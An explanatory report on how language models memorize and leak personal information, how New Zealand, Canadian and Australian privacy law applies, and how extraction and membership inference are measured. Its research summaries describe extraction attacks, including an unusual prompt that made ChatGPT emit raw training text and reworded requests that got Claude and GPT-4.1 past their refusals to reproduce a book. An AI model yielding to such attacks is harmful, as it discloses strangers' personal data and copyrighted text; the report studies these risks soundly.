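# Personal information memorized by AI models under the privacy laws of New Zealand, Canada and Australia

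## What do principles-based privacy laws require, and how do models come to store personal information?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, much of it copied from the public web. Those collections contain names, addresses, phone numbers and stories about real people, and a trained model can store some of this information and repeat it to strangers. New Zealand, Canada and Australia regulate the handling of personal information mainly through general privacy laws that predate the chatbots: New Zealand's *Privacy Act 2020*, Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), known as PIPEDA, and Australia's *Privacy Act 1988*.

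Suppose someone selling a used bicycle posts a mobile number once, on a hobby forum. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects the thread along with millions of others, and a developer trains a model on them. Years later a stranger asks a chatbot that uses the model how to reach a bike shop and receives the seller's number. The seller never dealt with the developer and may not learn what happened until people start calling.

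Something like the last step happened to Fernando, a Spanish engineer. Pérez Colomé (2026) reported in *El extraño caso del hombre* that a customer of an online pharmacy wrote to Fernando on WhatsApp in August to demand a refund. The customer then sent a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave Fernando's number as the pharmacy's. By October at least eight people had called or written, including a woman asking about laser treatment and a man looking for a second-hand mountain bike. When Fernando could trace the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but a Russian looking for work as a cook had got the number from ChatGPT.

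The case shows the harm more clearly than its cause. A number in an answer may come from what the model stored in training, but many chatbots also search the web. When the Gizmodo journalist Matt Novak asked for a phone number under that name in California, one chatbot seemed to run a search and returned the number of a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles. A model can also make up digits that happen to belong to someone. It is unlikely to produce Fernando's number repeatedly by chance, but a number that resembles a common placeholder could recur even if the training data contained no trace of its owner. The remedy depends on the cause, because a search result can be traced to a page that somebody can take down, while a stored number cannot.

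### Laws written as principles

A principles-based statute sets general duties. The organization first decides how they apply, and a regulator, tribunal or court decides if someone complains. New Zealand's ninth information privacy principle (IPP 9), for example, forbids an agency to keep personal information for longer than its lawful purposes require. A phone company must therefore work out how long it needs a former customer's number, whereas a detailed rule might require it to delete the number ninety days after the account closes. These duties depend largely on how words such as "reasonable" and "necessary" apply to the facts. Under IPP 8, an agency must take whatever steps are reasonable in the circumstances to check that information is accurate before using it, so it would have to check a credit file more carefully than a newsletter list.

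A statute is technology-neutral when its duties depend on what an organization does with information about people, not on the technology it uses. The New Zealand Act defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual" and mentions no medium. Schedule 1 of PIPEDA requires organizations to protect personal information "regardless of the format in which it is held", and its examples of safeguards range from locked filing cabinets to encryption. The schedule reproduces a code that became a Canadian national standard in 1996, long before today's language models.

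Under principles-based laws, a parliament does not need to legislate again for each new technology. The New Zealand Privacy Commissioner's *Artificial intelligence and the Information Privacy Principles* applies the existing principles both to building AI tools and to using them. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) takes the same view of the Australian Act in its October 2024 guidance for developers of generative AI. The drawback is that developers find out what "reasonable" means for a model only when a regulator issues guidance or a case is decided. These laws do contain some specific rules. IPP 13, for instance, restricts the reuse of another agency's identification numbers, and the New Zealand Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Act 2020* overview explains that the Commissioner can issue codes of practice that modify the Act for particular industries.

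Much of the laws' wording also assumes a record that someone can open. Under IPP 7, a person whose correction request fails can ask the agency to attach a statement to the disputed information so that the two are always read together. This is easy with a paper file or a database entry, but it is far from obvious what it would mean for a language model. Several of the other duties raise the same difficulty.

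### The duties and who owes them

The Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) are Australia's counterparts to the IPPs. PIPEDA sets out its duties in ten principles, numbered 4.1 to 4.10 in Schedule 1. Eight duties matter most for training data and models.

| Duty | In plain terms | New Zealand | Australia | PIPEDA, Schedule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Collect only what is necessary, by lawful and fair means | IPPs 1, 2, 4 | APP 3 | 4.3, 4.4 |
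| Notice | Tell people what you collect and why | IPPs 3, 3A | APP 5 | 4.2, 4.8 |
| Use and disclosure | Keep to the original purpose unless an exception applies | IPPs 10, 11 | APP 6 | 4.3, 4.5 |
| Security | Guard against loss, misuse and unauthorized access | IPP 5 | APP 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Accuracy | Check quality in proportion to the use | IPP 8 | APP 10 | 4.6 |
| Access | Show people what you hold about them | IPP 6 | APP 12 | 4.9 |
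| Correction | Fix errors, or record the dispute | IPP 7 | APP 13 | 4.9.5, 4.9.6 |
| Retention | Do not keep information longer than you need it | IPP 9 | APP 11.2 | 4.5.3 |

The newest principle, IPP 3A, took effect on 1 May 2026. It extends the duty of notice to information that an agency gets from someone other than the person concerned.

The three countries' laws differ in whether they start from consent or purpose. Under principle 4.3 of Canada's PIPEDA, an organization needs a person's knowledge and consent to collect, use or disclose information about them, unless an exception applies. In New Zealand, an agency may collect the information it needs for a lawful purpose connected with its work, normally from the person concerned, and the Act has no general consent requirement. Australia's law is closer to New Zealand's, but the OAIC notes that organizations generally need consent to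 collect sensitive information, which includes health details and political opinions.

New Zealand's Act has the broadest coverage of the three. It applies to businesses, public bodies and community organizations of every size, and to individuals, with exceptions for news reporting, the judicial work of courts and most domestic use. It also applies to anything an overseas company does in the course of carrying on business in New Zealand, even if the company has no office there and doesn't charge for its service, so it could apply to a free chatbot run from California. The regulator is the Privacy Commissioner.

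According to the OAIC, which enforces it, Australia's Privacy Act applies to Australian Government agencies, organizations with an annual turnover of more than A$3 million and some smaller ones. It also covers foreign companies that carry on business in Australia. The turnover threshold makes little difference to the large AI laboratories, but it could matter to small firms. The New Zealand Act would cover a two-person start-up in Auckland that scrapes profiles to adapt someone else's model, while the same firm in Sydney might be exempt unless it fell under an exception such as the one for businesses that trade in personal information. The exempt group has recently shrunk. Dynamic Business' *New anti-money laundering laws could get your business fined over privacy, too* describes how duties that began on 1 July 2026 exposed small law firms, accountants and estate agents to penalties under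 the Privacy Act.

Canada has no turnover threshold. Section 4 of PIPEDA covers every organization that collects, uses or discloses personal information in the course of commercial activities, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada enforces it. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own regulators and private-sector privacy statutes, which govern most activity within each province. The federal office and those three regulators jointly investigated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and published *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026; "the OpenAI findings") on 6 May 2026. OpenAI had argued that Canadian law could not apply to anything it did before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The regulators disagreed, partly because the company had developed the product with information from people in Canada or from Canadian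 websites.

The two older statutes, Canada's and Australia's, may soon change. Canada's Bill C-36, dated 15 June 2026, would replace PIPEDA's private-sector rules with a new act (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026, *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*). It was still pending in September (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*). Australia's government took comments until 18 September on draft amendments, which it presents as partly a response to AI (Attorney-General's Department, *Privacy Reform*).

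### Why predicting text can mean storing it

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. The model then performs a long series of arithmetic operations on the tokens to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, usually many billions of numbers, determine those probabilities.

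The weights start out random. In pre-training, the long first stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and compares its probabilities at each point with the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the penalty, called the loss, is −ln *p*. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

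Most of what reduces the loss is general, because spelling, grammar and common facts help with millions of sentences at once. For a phone number, general patterns can make digits likely after "call me on", and can even supply the prefix that a country's mobile numbers share, but the remaining digits follow no rule. If eight digits are arbitrary, a model that has stored nothing about them can do no better than give each a probability of one in ten, for a total loss of 8 × ln 10, or about 18.4. The loss can fall below that only if the weights come to favour those eight digits after that particular text, which means that they store the number. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the loss, whether that means learning a pattern or storing a string.

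Models don't automatically store what they train on, though. The bicycle seller's post causes one tiny adjustment to the weights among a vast number, and later adjustments may erase it. But a post usually gets copied. Other users quote it in replies, mirror sites republish the thread and later crawls collect it again, and each copy in the training data pushes the weights the same way.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which the OAIC defines as modifying a trained model with a smaller, targeted dataset to suit a more specialized use. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on transcripts from its helpline adds more personal information, this time from people whose identity the clinic knows. Developers also fine-tune on sample conversations and human ratings to turn a text predictor into a polite assistant. This changes which outputs are likely but does not necessarily remove what the model stored during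 pre-training.

### Where the number may sit

The seller's number can be stored in four separate places, and deleting it from one does not remove it from the others. One is the raw scraped dataset, which contains the text as the crawler copied it, with username and date. This dataset consists of ordinary files, so an employee can search for the number and delete the line.

The filtered training set is what remains after the developer removes duplicates, spam and unwanted sites. Some developers also mask the text, replacing names and numbers with placeholders. A filter may catch the seller's number at this stage, though the raw files still contain it, or may miss it because the seller wrote the digits as words.

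Training on the filtered set produces the model's weights. They contain no entry for the seller, and searching them for the number's digits won't find it. Finding out whether the weights encode the number requires running the model or analysing the weights with specialized methods. Deleting the post from both datasets after training does not change the weights, and if the developer has released them for download, everyone who downloaded them still has a copy.

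Outputs are the text that users receive. The same question may produce a memorized detail in one reply and not in the next, because the software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. An output can also contain details from a web search or the user's prompt that were never stored in the weights. Outputs can be false, but the OAIC and the New Zealand Privacy Commissioner both still count made-up information about an identifiable person as personal information.

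Researchers use "memorization" to mean the storing of specific training content in a model's weights in a way that lets someone recover it from the model. A model that has only learned the usual format of phone numbers has not memorized any of them. Extraction means recovering memorized content by querying the model or analysing its weights. Regurgitation happens when a model repeats memorized content in its output, whether or not anyone was trying to get it. The stranger who wanted a bike shop was not attempting extraction, but if the number came from the weights, the reply was regurgitation.

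Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. It can work where extraction fails, because a model may have an unusually low loss on a post and still be unable to reproduce it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. A blocklist stops listed names or details from appearing in prompts or outputs without changing the model's weights.

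## How much personal information can be extracted from trained models?

Researchers have recovered real names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses from trained models, including a version of ChatGPT then in public use. A large general-purpose model seems unlikely to repeat personal details that appeared online only once or twice. The chance can be much higher for details in a small private dataset that a company used for fine-tuning. Published extraction rates differ enormously, partly because researchers count different things.

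### Three measures of memorization

A test for verbatim memorization checks whether a model reproduces training text exactly. In the most common version, which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues describe in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), the tester takes 100 consecutive tokens of known training data and gives the model the first 50. The passage counts as memorized if the model continues with the other 50 exactly. Testers often have the model choose its most probable token at every step, so each passage gets a yes or no result. For the bicycle seller, the tester would give the model the forum post up to "call me on" and check whether it continues with the right digits.

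A yes-or-no test can miss a detail that the model produces only some of the time. Probabilistic memorization instead measures how likely the model is to produce the detail. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. If the seller's number has eight arbitrary digits, each one token, and the model gives every correct digit a probability of 42%, the whole number has a probability of 0.42^8, or about 0.1%. A random guess would have one chance in a hundred million of being right.

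If a string has probability *q* of appearing in each reply, and the replies are independent, it appears at least once in *n* replies with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For the seller's number and 1,000 queries, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 queries. Researchers call a string (*n*, *p*)-discoverable if it appears in at least one of *n* replies with probability *p* or more, according to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The seller's number would be (1000, 0.63)-discoverable.

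If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving the right number in each reply, the risk from one curious stranger is very small, because the stranger would rarely see that number and would have trouble telling it from the wrong ones. But a service asked the same question a million times would give out the right number about a thousand times.

A record's counterfactual memorization score is its average loss across models that did not train on it, minus its average loss across models that did. If the text gives Jane Smith's address as jane.smith@gmail.com, a model may complete the address correctly without having trained on it, because so many addresses follow that pattern. The verbatim test would count this as memorized, but the counterfactual score would be close to zero. This measure comes closest to isolating what one person's record contributed, but it requires training extra models. Retraining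 for every record would take too much computation, so researchers train a limited number of models and leave a different part of the data out of each, but even this is not possible for outsiders studying a commercial model.

### Extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) gave the first big demonstration, using GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Carlini and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of text samples, checked 1,800 of those that looked most like copies, and confirmed 604 as memorized. Of the 604, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact information. Most of the others were material such as news, log files, licences and forum posts. The attack did not target particular people, so it showed that a model could leak someone's phone number but not how likely it was to leak any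 given number.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked the model behind ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Fine-tuning the model to act as a chatbot had seemed to suppress memorized text, but an unusual prompt made it abandon its conversational style and produce raw text, some of it copied directly from the training data. According to Xiong and colleagues, the attack yielded up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as typical user queries did. In a sample of the outputs, 16.9% contained memorized names, phone numbers, addresses or similar details.

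That percentage describes the model's outputs under one attack and does not directly measure how many people in the training data were exposed. The team told OpenAI before publishing, and OpenAI later changed ChatGPT to refuse such requests. This did not remove the memorized text from the model's weights.

More recent work on commercial models has focused on books because of copyright lawsuits. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave four production models a book's opening words and repeatedly asked them to continue until they stopped. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, and the team recovered 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team varied the request many times until a version got past the safeguards. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after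 the first chapter, at 4.0%. The team notified the four companies in September 2025 and found in December that the method still worked on some of the systems.

These models are no longer the latest, but the experiment shows that long stretches of memorized text can be extracted from a commercial product despite its safeguards. It is weaker evidence about the bicycle seller, because the web contains an enormous number of copies, quotations and discussions of *Harry Potter*. The result was unusual even among books. The team tried eleven copyrighted titles, and most experiments recovered 10% or less.

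Models whose weights anyone can download raise the same issue, and people can run them without a company's filters. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes the full reconstruction of one highly memorized book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, starting with a single short piece of the original.

### Copies, patterns and lucky guesses

Critics argue that many reported extractions of personal information are not extractions at all. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* They chose three multilingual models whose training data is public and collected passages in 32 languages that contained one name, one e-mail address and one phone number. They then gave each model the 100 tokens before an e-mail address or phone number and checked whether it produced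 the right one.

The largest model, with 13 billion weights, recovered 527 e-mail addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). Luo and colleagues then measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. The average overlap was 90% for the e-mail addresses the model recovered and 50% for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, it was 85% and 18%. Many of the phone numbers were recovered from prompts that included a fax number or extension differing by only a digit or two. When the team counted only cases with low overlap, recoveries fell almost to zero. When the overlap was high, the models could also complete addresses from passages outside their training data, which they cannot have done from memory.

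Given only a person's name, the same model produced the right e-mail address about 0.06% of the time and almost never the right phone number. Roughly 80% of the addresses the three models recovered were at Gmail, and they closely resembled the owners' names.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone. About 0.3% of what the largest model produced was real, which they call negligible. That came to 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers. Some may have belonged to businesses, since the lists also contained generic "info@" addresses, but the low percentage would be little comfort to a person whose private number was included. Luo and colleagues acknowledge limits to the study, such as leaving out fine-tuning and more specialized attacks. The largest model they tested is also small by current standards.

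A sensible way to answer the critics is to measure how often a model correctly reproduces text it has not seen. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion weights and public training data, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predated the end of training and 5,000 from entries written afterwards. Given 50 tokens of context, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorized. Prediction could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens instead of 10, the rates were 0.74% for the older passages and at most 0.04% for the newer ones.

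Phone numbers are short, so this might seem to disqualify most evidence about them. But ten tokens of encyclopedia prose are often predictable, and eight arbitrary digits aren't, unless the prompt gives them away. What counts is how probable the string would be without memorization. Cooper and colleagues turn this into a formal test. They calculate the model's probability for the suspect string, do the same for *N* comparable strings from outside the training data, and compute

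(1 + the number of comparison strings that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1).

For the seller, the comparison strings could be numbers from 999 similar forum posts written after training ended. If the seller's number scored higher than all of them, the result would be 1/1,000, meaning an unseen number would score that high in only about one test in a thousand. A prompt that already contains most of the number would make the comparison unfair, because it would raise the score whether or not the model had memorized the number. The test also needs the model's probabilities, which chatbot companies often do not reveal.

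Other researchers go further than Luo and colleagues and argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, because models can complete passages verbatim that were not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that some of those supposedly unseen passages had near-copies in the training data. Their own experiment with Llama 3.1 70B also supports using extraction as evidence of memorization. They compared books in the training data with later books by the same authors, and by that standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, differences that are hard to attribute to chance.

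However, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other passages were so improbable that producing one would take longer than the age of the universe. A model's weights may therefore contain traces of a phone number that nobody could ever extract, so failing to extract the number doesn't prove that the traces are absent.

### Leaks without an attack

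Attacks show what a determined person can extract from a model, but the strangers who called Fernando had only asked a chatbot for help. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared attacks with ordinary requests. The study used three models with fully public training data, in English and Danish, and searched that data for every passage the models produced. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, as a range over four combinations of model and dataset.

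| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence on a subject close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing at all | 1.9–41.4% |

Ordinary sentences led to far less copying than the attack (third row). Surprisingly, the highest figure in the last row belongs to OLMo 3, a successor to OLMo 2. When Barmina and colleagues examined OLMo 3's longest matches, 72 of 100 were coding exercises and code. Comma, a smaller English model, produced mostly licences, code and template pages. The model trained further on Danish text repeated formulaic notices from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers.

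As critics point out, much of what models repeat is boilerplate that appears many times in the training data, but not all of it is. When Barmina and colleagues counted only passages that occur once in the data, Comma still copied such a passage in 6.6% of its unprompted outputs, slightly more often than when it was attacked.

These figures don't directly measure the risk to the bicycle seller. All three models were base models, which have had no fine-tuning, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the results to chatbots. A phone number is also much shorter than 50 tokens, so their test would count a leak only if the model also repeated the text around the number. There is much less evidence about contact details in everyday chatbot use than about licences and code.

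### What raises the risk

Repetition in the training data has the best-documented effect on memorization. Xiong and colleagues cite one experiment in which a model generated ten times as much memorized text as models trained on the same data without duplicates. In another, memorization rose faster than the number of copies, so text with few copies was seldom memorized.

Most such evidence comes from models that were already trained, where it is difficult to tell whether a passage was memorized because it was repeated or because it was easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by planting template biographies of invented people in the training data, with details such as birthdays, universities and e-mail addresses. They randomly assigned each biography to appear up to 256 times, then trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion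 or 500 billion tokens.

When the smaller dataset contained 16 copies of a person's biography, someone who knew nearly everything else about that person could infer the missing detail from the 8-billion-weight model with close to 100% accuracy. Someone who knew only the person's name was much less accurate. The larger model memorized text after fewer repetitions than the smaller one, and the same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset. The finished model had not memorized planted text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when the text appeared only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread throughout.

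These results give reasons to expect both more and less memorization of a single forum post in commercial models. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as Hubble's larger dataset, which should heavily dilute one post. But commercial models are also far larger than Hubble's, which should increase memorization, and a number that its owner puts in a forum signature could appear in hundreds of threads.

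Fine-tuning on a small private dataset leaves little other text to dilute the personal information. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu et al., 2026) fine-tuned models on student essays containing real names and contact details, invented files about job applicants, and clinical cases with invented patient identifiers added. It then withheld the applicant's file or the patient's case and tested whether the model still favoured the right answer, mostly by comparing the probabilities the model gave to secrets that were in the training data and secrets that were not. This test is more sensitive than extraction, so the results show how much a model stored, not how easily a stranger could obtain it.

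Models memorized more when the dataset was smaller, when each training step changed the weights more, and when training continued after performance on unseen data had stopped improving. Stopping at that point, as many developers do, prevented much of the memorization but not all of it.

Good average performance can hide memorized personal information, which should worry organizations that rely on overall results. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed 20 examples whose answer was an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit figure, into a set of about 2,000 examples whose answers the model could read from the file. The model memorized the 20 numbers almost perfectly, while its average performance looked healthy. A clinic's helpline transcripts have a similar structure, with an occasional phone number in a mass of routine conversation. *TRAP* also proposes a training method to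 prevent this memorization, which a later section examines along with other defences.

Xiong and colleagues report from a long series of studies that larger models usually memorize more, and *Hubble* reports the same. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found this when they trained models for too long, but they found no consistent effect of size when they stopped training at the best point. An organization therefore can't assume that choosing a small model for fine-tuning will protect the people in its records.

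The evidence on how language affects leakage is weaker. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned small models on medical sentences in four languages, then prompted them with five-word openings from the training text. They recovered more than 8,000 distinct passages in Italian and over 6,000 in Spanish, but only about 1,200 in French and fewer than 1,000 in English. They attribute the gap to how repetitive the languages are and how words divide into tokens. But each language had its own starting model from a different developer, so the gap may be due as much to the models as to the languages. With membership inference, English appeared the most exposed. Luo and colleagues, who used the same models for all 32 languages, found no systematic link between leakage and the amount of text available in a language.

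### What models associate with a name

Word-for-word tests miss facts about a person that a model states in words found nowhere in its training data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) therefore treats personal information in a model as a set of associations between a person, a property and a value, such as the seller, place of residence and Hamilton. On this view, the model has memorized an association if it can reliably supply the value, whatever the wording.

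*Hubble* provides good evidence that models store associations as well as text. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of the biographies instead of exact copies, and the personal details were still recoverable. With many repetitions, someone who knew only the name was better at recovering details from the 8-billion-weight model trained on reworded versions than from the one trained on exact copies. Removing exact duplicates may therefore leave a well-documented person's details just as easy to recover.

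The most direct evidence about ordinary people comes from an audit tool that Staufer and Morehouse (2026) built for *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*. Participants entered their full name and the true values of a few characteristics, chosen from a list of 50. The tool put the name into several short statements, each ending in a two-character fragment of a word, and had the model restore the word. Some fragments came from the true answer, and 20 were random. The tool then ranked the model's answers by how often they appeared and how probable they were.

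*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies with 303 adults from 19 EU countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of the 50 personal characteristics tested, and its average accuracy across all 50 was 45%. It was right about sex or gender for 94.4% of the participants who tested that characteristic, sexual orientation for 82.9%, native language for 77.8% and eye colour for 74.3%.

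The figures are less alarming than they sound because most of these traits have few possible values, and a name often suggests some of them. A model that answered "heterosexual" for everyone would score well on sexual orientation. For participants who thought that their name revealed their national or cultural background, 50.3% of answers were correct, against 28.4% for the rest. Staufer and colleagues point out that accuracy stayed high for less common traits such as blue eyes, so the model was not simply choosing the most common value. However, the fragments from the true answer may have given the model a hint, which weakens that argument.

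The study produced little evidence about the details that worried people most. The 155 people in an earlier survey were most concerned that a model might produce their phone number, medical conditions or place of residence. When they used the tool, fewer than 3% chose to test their phone number or a medical condition. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that a model would rarely produce an ordinary person's phone number from their name alone, though they tested much smaller models than GPT-4o.

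Staufer and colleagues tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names, and the models were clearly more confident about the famous people. The commercial models often named a famous person's religion, party membership or sexual orientation with a precision above 80%. A correct full date of birth is especially strong evidence of memorization, since a random guess would succeed less than once in 35,000 attempts. For invented names, models sometimes confidently gave a default answer, such as "+1", the North American dialling code, for a phone number.

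A correct answer about an ordinary person could therefore come from a memorized record, clues in the name or the conversation, scattered facts that the model combined, or what is common in the population. The reply looks the same in every case, so identifying the source takes evidence from outside the model, ideally the training data, which OpenAI has not published for GPT-4o. Staufer and colleagues could only ask participants whether they had ever shared the information online.

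## Can anyone tell whether a person's data was used in training?

A developer that kept its training files can search them for a person's name. Anyone else has to infer the answer from the model's behavior, and the standard method is membership inference. This can be accurate for fine-tuned models and for unusual records, but it can rarely determine reliably whether a large general-purpose model was trained on a particular web page.

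### How the test works

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced membership inference, a way to test whether a particular record was used to train a model, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They tried it on models from commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's, using data that included hospital discharge records. The tester must already have the record. Training lowers a model's loss (its prediction error) on the text it uses, so a low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. This is weak evidence on its own, because any model has a low loss on predictable text such as a standard cookie notice.

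The usual correction is to compare the model with reference models that did not train on the record. Suppose the model under test has an average loss of 2.1 per token on the bicycle seller's post, and similar models trained without the post average 2.4. The post's score is the difference, 0.3. The tester then calculates the same score for many comparable posts that were not in the training data and sets a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. If the seller's post exceeds it, the test is positive.

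That 1% is the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of training posts that exceed the same threshold. A stronger version, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and calculates which group's losses on that record better match the tested model's loss.

Researchers also report a summary figure called the AUC, the probability that a random record from the training data scores higher than a random record from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test with a fairly high AUC can still have a very low true-positive rate at a threshold strict enough to support an accusation.

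### Why most positive results can be wrong

Even a strict threshold produces mostly false alarms when few of the tested records were in the training data. Suppose a privacy group tests a million forum posts, of which 1 in 10,000 was in the training set. Its test correctly flags 10% of the posts that were in the set and wrongly flags 1% of those that were not. The training set contains 100 of the posts, and the test flags 10 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 posts. Only 10 of the 10,009 positive results are right, or about 0.1%.

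A positive result multiplies the odds that a post was in the training set by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 10 here. Odds of 1 to 9,999 therefore become roughly 1 to 1,000. If half of the posts had been in the training set, a positive result from the same test would be right 91% of the time. A seller who knows that the developer crawled that forum starts with much better odds than someone testing posts at random, but outsiders often have no good estimate of the starting odds.

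### Evidence on large language models

Early attempts to detect whether a text was in the training data did poorly. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on models with public training data and up to 12 billion weights. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for almost every kind of text. The researchers attributed this to the amount of training data, most of which a model sees only about once, and to the overlap between documents inside and outside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia text outside the training data also appeared in it.

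Those attacks took little computation, and four of the five used no reference model, so the poor results could have been due to the attacks themselves. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion weights and running LiRA with 128 reference models for each target. Under normal training conditions, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It reached 0.797 when one model was trained on its data ten times over, but developers rarely train that way on web text.

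About half of the records tested had been used in training. Of the 1,000 that the LiRA membership test ranked as most likely to have been used, 713 had been. None of the 713 was practical to extract, since the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A positive membership test is therefore weak evidence that a stranger could get the content out of the model.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured more directly how a single document affects a model. They sorted documents into 7,814 closely matched pairs and chose one from each pair by coin flip. They then re-ran a late stage of training for the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 with the chosen documents added to the data. For reference, they used the developer's released model, which had trained on the same data without the added documents.

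Seeing a document once left a trace in the model. Among documents the model had not seen before, the inserted one gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But the effect varied so much between documents that the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a 1% false-positive rate. The test also used a better reference model than any outsider would have.

With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and 5.5% of scientific papers. Easier detection of forum posts weakens the bicycle seller's privacy but improves the seller's chances of proving a case, and both effects depend on the reference. Across all document types, the average detection rate was 16.5% with the ideal reference, 8.2% with a model retrained from the published recipe and 2.8% with an earlier public version of the model.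 When Banaei and colleagues inserted a paper eight times instead of once, detection rose from 6% to 79%, although they had only about 100 pairs for that test.

The same traces add up across a collection of documents. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% false-positive rate. The operator of a support forum might therefore get good evidence of whether a model trained on the forum's archive, even where a member could learn nothing about one post. The documents compared must be of the same kind, though, because training on some scientific papers also lowered the model's loss on papers it had never seen. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

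### Can a test prove it?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no membership test of ordinary data can prove that a commercial model was trained on it. A convincing test needs a known false-positive rate, meaning how often a model trained without the record would give the same result. Measuring this rate would require retraining the model without the record, and outsiders have neither the training data nor the money to do that.

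The common substitute is to compare the record with documents published after training ended. Those documents differ in other ways, such as mentioning later events, so a model's output may differ between them and the record whether or not it trained on the record. Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts fails for another reason. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the rejected names, because its training data would include reviews and encyclopedia entries about the books.

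In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership inference tests often misclassify records that closely resemble a real training record. They described how a company accused of misusing data could discredit the auditor in court by showing the judge those errors.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof that a model was trained on particular data. One is extraction of a long, distinctive passage from the model. Another is a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in the wording of a text, which can show up in the output of a model trained on it. The third is a canary, a random string that a publisher hides in a page before any crawler visits. If the publisher chose the string at random, a model that never trained on it has at most a 1% chance of ranking it among the most probable 1% of the strings the publisher could have chosen.

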